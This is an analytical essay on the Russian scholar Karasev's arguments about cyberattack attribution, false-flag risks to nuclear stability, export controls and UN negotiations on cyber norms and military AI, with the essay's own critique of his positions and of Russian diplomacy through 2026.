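Since no international body investigates cyberattacks, governments announce their own findings. Karasev objects to this practice, known as public attribution, because politicians can "appoint" a culprit and allies may accept the claim without seeing evidence. The practice became more consequential in 2018, when the United States planned to coordinate accusations and responses with a coalition of partners. His objection has merit because an accused state has no neutral place to contest the accusation. But some accusations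 are detailed. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six named Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks and described how they had worked, though no court has tested the charges.

Karasev does not keep to his own standard either. In 2013 he wrote that the authorship of Stuxnet was in dispute, but by 2019 he was complaining that nobody had brought international proceedings against the United States over the attack, as if US responsibility were settled. Journalists have reported in detail that the United States and Israel created Stuxnet. Neither government has admitted it, and no international inquiry has established it, so by his own test blaming the United States is a public attribution.

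Karasev's argument is stronger on false-flag attacks, in which the attacker plants clues that point to somebody else. He warns in his 2020 article that a third party could use one during a crisis to set two nuclear powers against each other, perhaps by attacking a dam or a nuclear power station. Attackers have already used the technique in the malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics, which contained false signs of North Korean origin. In 2020 American prosecutors charged the same Russian officers with that attack. Researchers took weeks to work out that the signs were false, and a government facing a missile alert would have only minutes.

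### The price of a cyber weapon

Karasev thinks such a third party need not be a state. Attackers can work from ordinary computers, and they can buy information about undisclosed software flaws and hire specialists on the black market. He concludes that cyber weapons have "relatively low barriers for entry", that terrorists and criminal groups could acquire them, and that even a small country can become a great cyber power.

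Just before drawing this conclusion, Karasev cites an estimate by experts at the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab that Stuxnet cost $100 million to develop. He also says that an attack powerful enough to provoke nuclear retaliation would need long preparation by a team with models of the target's systems. These facts suggest that such an attack would be difficult to carry out, but Karasev argues that the attacker would not need an advanced industrial and scientific base. This argument is reasonable for governments, as $100 million is roughly the price of one modern fighter aircraft. It is less convincing for terrorists, few of whom could raise the money, recruit the team and build a copy of a secret system to practise on.

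His argument would be clearer if he separated two kinds of attack. Stealing data or shutting down a poorly protected company is cheap, but physically destroying well-guarded equipment, as Stuxnet did, is expensive. Part of his claim still holds in the false-flag scenario, since a group could do great harm with a fairly simple attack if it came at the worst moment of a crisis and one nuclear power blamed the other.

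Karasev calls the spread of these tools "practically uncontrolled". The nearest thing to a control is the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which participating states coordinate their export rules for conventional arms and for goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 they added network surveillance systems and "intrusion software" to the control lists. In 2017 they made two exceptions for intrusion software technology. One covers vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. The other covers exchanging information with people handling a cybersecurity incident.

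Karasev believes these exceptions open the way to "quasi-legal proliferation". A seller could present the transfer of an attack tool as help with a repair. But the two definitions he quotes apply only to exchanges with people or organisations responsible for fixing the problem, so they do not cover selling a flaw to an attacker. Without the exceptions, a researcher who found a flaw in foreign software might need an export licence to warn its maker, and the flaw would stay unfixed for longer. A more basic weakness of the arrangement is that each participating state decides for itself what to license. Even strict licensing would not affect the flaws that governments discover and keep for their own use.

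## Rules for state conduct in cyberspace and military AI

Export controls do little to stop the spread of cyber weapons, so Karasev also looks to agreements on how states may use them. In 2020 he prioritized a narrow arrangement between Russia and the United States, but by 2022 he was asking for binding rules.

### From nuclear safeguards to binding rules

At the end of his 2020 article, Karasev urged the two countries to start by protecting nuclear command and control, and missile defence, from third parties. He meant protection from both ordinary hacking and deception with false data. Limiting the work to third parties made it politically easier, because neither government would have to discuss its operations against the other. It also left out the two countries themselves, which are probably the best equipped to attack these systems. Missile defence is a surprising choice for a Russian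 scholar, given how often Moscow has called American missile defences destabilising.

Karasev cited as a precedent a joint statement of June 2013, in which Presidents Obama and Putin agreed to share information about malicious software and to open direct lines for use in a cyber incident. One line ran through the centres that already handled nuclear notifications. Karasev noted that the two presidents did this without common terminology or a multilateral agreement. He offered it as an alternative to the slower route of having groups of like-minded states settle rules among themselves before Russia and the United States could agree on anything.

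In the 2022 article, Karasev called the need for binding de-escalation mechanisms obvious. He argued that when tension is high and time is short, any incident that one side sees as crossing a red line could set off increasingly destructive responses. He wanted states to agree first on which cyber threats endanger military and strategic stability, and then on ways to prevent incidents. He also wanted them to look again at President Putin's proposal for a global agreement not to strike first with cyber means, which he compared to a promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

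Putin made that proposal on 25 September 2020, less than three weeks after Karasev's earlier article came out, which partly explains the shift. In the same statement, he offered Washington regular talks, open crisis channels, mutual guarantees against election interference and an incident-prevention agreement modelled on the 1972 Soviet-American agreement on incidents at sea. He addressed the no-first-strike proposal to all countries, but as a political commitment that would not be legally binding, although Karasev says the situation calls for binding rules.

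As of 2026, the 2022 article is his latest known statement on these questions. Later statements by Russian officials are not evidence of his views.

### Voluntary norms and a divided UN

Russia brought the subject to the UN in 1998 with a warning about "information wars". From 2004 the main forum was a series of small Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), whose state-appointed members worked by consensus. The Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which Russia proposed in 2018, let every UN member take part.

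| Years | Forum | Participants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | Fourth GGE | 20 states | Report with voluntary norms |
| 2016–2017 | Fifth GGE | 25 states | No agreed report |
| 2019–2021 | Sixth GGE | 25 states | Agreed report, May 2021 |
| 2019–2021 | First OEWG | Open to all members | Agreed report, March 2021 |
| 2021–2025 | Second OEWG | Open to all members | Agreed report, July 2025 |
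| From 2026 | Global Mechanism | Open to all members | First substantive plenary, July 2026 |

Karasev counts the 2015 norms among the GGEs' main achievements and thinks two of them could help protect strategic stability. Under one, a state should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity that breaches its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure. Under the other, states should protect their own critical infrastructure. Both are non-binding "soft law". He adds that they lack a clear procedure for applying them and that basic terms have no agreed meaning. He cites the Russian scholar Anatoly Streltsov, who argues that states cannot properly base their obligations in the ICT environment on sovereignty until they agree where each country's part of that environment ends.

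The next group was supposed to work out how to apply the norms, but failed. Karasev attributes this to "contradictions" between states without explaining them in either article. The main dispute was over whether the report should confirm that the right of self-defence and humanitarian law apply to cyber operations, as the United States and its allies wanted. Cuba's expert objected publicly that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. Russian policy rested on a similar idea. Andrei Krutskikh, then Putin's special representative on information security, had said in 2015 that Russia and its partners wanted to prevent the military and political use of ICT, not to "legalise" and regulate conflict in cyberspace.

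One side reasonably feared that rules for fighting could make fighting seem acceptable, and the other that armies that already have cyber units could fight without rules. Karasev thinks militarisation has already happened, so his analysis supports regulation more than the Russian position did.

In 2018 the General Assembly approved two rival groups, a new GGE backed by the United States and an OEWG backed by Russia, though both countries took part in both groups.

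### The opening of 2021

Presidents Biden and Putin met in Geneva on 16 June 2021 and agreed to start consultations on cybersecurity. Shakirov wrote in a commentary for RIAC that the subject had never before been a top priority at a summit between the two countries. Biden said he had given Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits. By early September the two sides had held at least four rounds of talks, according to PIR Center (2021), a Moscow arms control think tank.

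In December the General Assembly adopted a resolution that Russia and the United States had drafted together. Karasev treats it as a success to build on and quotes its reference to additional binding obligations. But states noted only the "possibility" of developing such obligations in the future, "if appropriate", which Washington could support without wanting a treaty.

Karasev also gets the order of events wrong when he presents the successful end of the GGE and the OEWG as a sign that the summit had helped diplomacy. Both groups had finished before the presidents met, so if there was any influence, the groups probably influenced the summit.

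The thaw between Russia and the United States ended after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In April a senior official of Russia's Security Council said that Washington had withdrawn from the talks and closed the channel. Karasev finished his article weeks later but does not mention this. He writes that both countries are ready to take steps towards regulation and that the question is what form their cooperation will take. PIR Center's *Chapter 8. Russia’s Cyber Diplomacy* (2024) gives a less hopeful account, describing the thaw of 2021 and early 2022 as "rather an aberration" after which Russia turned towards non-Western countries.

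In a RIAC commentary, Elena Zinovieva, a professor at MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university in Moscow, blames Washington for the break. That is hard to accept, since the break followed an invasion. She argues more convincingly that the OEWG still gave the two governments a place to talk, which mattered because blaming the wrong country for an incident can lead to escalation.

### A permanent forum with old disputes

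The second OEWG ended in July 2025 with a consensus report, despite more than three years of war in Ukraine. It had also set up a global directory of contact points so that governments know whom to call abroad during an incident, but it did not produce a treaty. Its successor, the Global Mechanism, is a permanent forum, so states no longer have to negotiate a new mandate every few years. Plenary sessions make the decisions and informal thematic groups do the detailed work, as interface's *From launch to delivery* explains.

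At the organisational session in March 2026, Russia disputed how the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, had been nominated and insisted that all decisions be made by consensus, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. States failed to agree on an agenda at that session, but adopted one without objection when the first substantive plenary opened on 20 July.

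*Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (NAIIS, 2026) reports that Russia used the plenary to call for legally binding agreements, a better contact directory and cyber exercises for developing countries under UN auspices. NAIIS is a Russian association whose main task is to support state policy on information security, and it wants the forum to move towards a UN convention. NAIIS, which itself attends as a non-governmental organisation, calls the chair's wish to involve such organisations "debatable".

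In July the European Union promoted "concrete action" and a cyberspace that is "open, free, stable and secure", according to the EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026). Western governments have generally argued that existing law already applies and that states should carry out the norms they have before writing new ones. Russia's insistence on consensus protects it from unwelcome decisions but makes the Western position harder to overcome, because any opponent can block Russia's convention.

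Russia has been looking for allies in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries. In October 2026 Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov told RIA Novosti, a state news agency, that Russia's priorities largely matched ASEAN's and that the two sides had agreed to work together more closely at the UN. The Global Mechanism's thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Launch of Global Mechanism on ICTs for International Security* (2026). Russia still wants binding rules, but states have not agreed to negotiate them.

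### Could anyone verify a no-first-strike pledge?

Neither a cyber pledge nor a nuclear no-first-use promise, such as the one the Soviet Union made in 1982 and Russia dropped in 1993, can be verified in advance. Karasev's comparison of the two fails because a breach of a cyber pledge would not be as obvious. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and the victim of a missile attack will usually know where the missile came from.

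If malware shuts down part of a country's power grid, the government must decide whether this was a strike or a spying operation that went wrong. It must then find out who did it, and whether the attacker was responding to an earlier operation by the government's own agencies. The American and Russian intrusions into each other's power grids that *The New York Times* reported in 2019 show the difficulty. If planting code counts as a strike, both countries may already have struck, and each can say that the other struck first. If only damage counts, both can stay inside each other's networks without breaking the pledge until one of them causes damage.

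Karasev acknowledges that states have no agreed definition of an armed attack in cyberspace. The UN's 1974 definition of aggression depends on the use of armed force, and he thinks cyber operations could meet it only in very limited scenarios. A pledge that used this threshold would not cover most hostile cyber activity.

Denial is a further problem. In *International information security is a way to peace, not war*, Lyukmanov (2023), then director of the Foreign Ministry's information security department, denied that there was hard evidence of malicious Russian cyber activity, years after the US had brought detailed charges over NotPetya. John Demers, the American official who announced those charges in October 2020, had called Putin's recent offer of cooperation propaganda. Without a neutral investigator, a pledge would probably lead to more such exchanges.

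The pledge could even make false-flag attacks more attractive. If the right to respond depends on who struck first, a third party can give one power a justification for retaliating by making the other look like the first attacker. Karasev worries about this kind of provocation but does not connect it to the pledge.

A promise not to attack first may deter some attacks even if attribution is slow, because an investigation that takes two months can still justify sanctions and embarrass a government. But it cannot help leaders who must decide within minutes. For them, a ban on certain targets would be more useful than a ban on attacking first. Karasev mentions a possible model, Article 56 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which gives special protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. States could similarly promise never to interfere with nuclear command systems,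 whoever started the conflict. Investigators would still have to identify the intruder, but they would not have to establish who started the conflict.

Such a ban would make it harder for each military to gather the intelligence it wants about the other's nuclear forces. The crisis lines of 2013 require less of both sides. A government that finds something alarming can call and ask about it, and even an answer it does not trust may delay retaliation while engineers check. Karasev's older and more modest proposals are therefore more convincing than the pledge.

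### Whose security would a treaty protect?

Western governments also distrust the kind of treaty Russia wants, because Russia's concept of information security covers harmful influence on people's minds. In 2011 Russia, China and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct at the UN under which states would have promised to help curb information that undermined other countries' political, economic and social stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment". Critics conclude that a treaty with this wording would give censorship international approval and protect rulers as much as computer networks.

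Shitkov, Polyakova and Smirnov (2025) give a blunt Russian reply in *Формирование международного режима в области информационной безопасности* ("Formation of an International Regime in Information Security"), which they completed in 2022. They say the United States takes psychological threats very seriously and has the world's most powerful propaganda system, including Hollywood and American social networks. In their view, Washington avoids binding documents because it does not want limits on using that system. Lyukmanov (2022) is milder in *Interview by Acting Director of the Department of International Information Security*, calling different approaches "natural" because communities want to preserve what makes them unique.

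The charge of double standards has some merit. The European Union banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik in March 2022, so Western governments also treat some content as a security matter. But American motives do not determine what a treaty would allow governments to do to their own citizens. The critics fear measures like Russia's March 2022 law against "false information" about its armed forces.

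Karasev could have avoided much of this dispute by proposing a treaty limited to protecting nuclear command, preventing incidents and keeping crisis lines open, none of which requires rules about content. Western states would find such a treaty easier to consider, but he did not say in 2022 whether he would accept one.

### Autonomous weapons and military AI

Karasev comes closest to criticising his own government when he writes about autonomous weapons. Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) can select and attack targets without further human action. States have discussed them since 2014 under a UN convention on inhumane conventional weapons. A separate GGE affirmed in 2017 that humanitarian law fully applies to them. In 2018 it produced ten possible guiding principles, one of which was that states developing or buying such weapons should consider hacking, false data and the risk of terrorists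 acquiring them.

Several leading states then refused to negotiate a binding ban on developing and producing LAWS. Karasev calls this "a significant step backward" and names Russia alongside the United States, Israel, South Korea and Australia. He quotes the Russian delegate, Vladimir Yermakov, who doubted the group's prospects because no working systems or agreed definitions existed and states' approaches differed too much.

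Two of those three objections also apply to cyberspace, where Karasev reports missing definitions and deep disagreement. Russia still wants a binding treaty there. Karasev does not comment on this contrast, but it suggests that Moscow's view of a treaty depends less on whether the terms are settled than on whose weapons it would restrict.

Russia has kept to its position. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. That month it also passed a broader resolution on military AI by 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The expert group continued under a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement by 2026, without deciding whether the agreement should be binding.

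The Global Mechanism treats AI mainly as a tool for attackers. In July 2026, delegates said AI could find software flaws automatically and help groups with fewer resources mount attacks, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). They also asked the forum not to duplicate the UN's other work on AI.

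Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, at a meeting without Russia that produced the most prominent recent statements on human control. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in "The AI arms race has a new front", reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...", notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

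Russia wants such rules made at the UN. In September Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov had told the General Assembly that the UN should have the central role in information security and had opposed closed formats, the Russian news site Life.ru reported. Karasev's 2020 plan was also for two powers, but it assumed that Russia would be one of them. The Shenzhen understanding is also weaker than the 2015 norms he criticised as soft law because, unlike those norms, it is not in writing.
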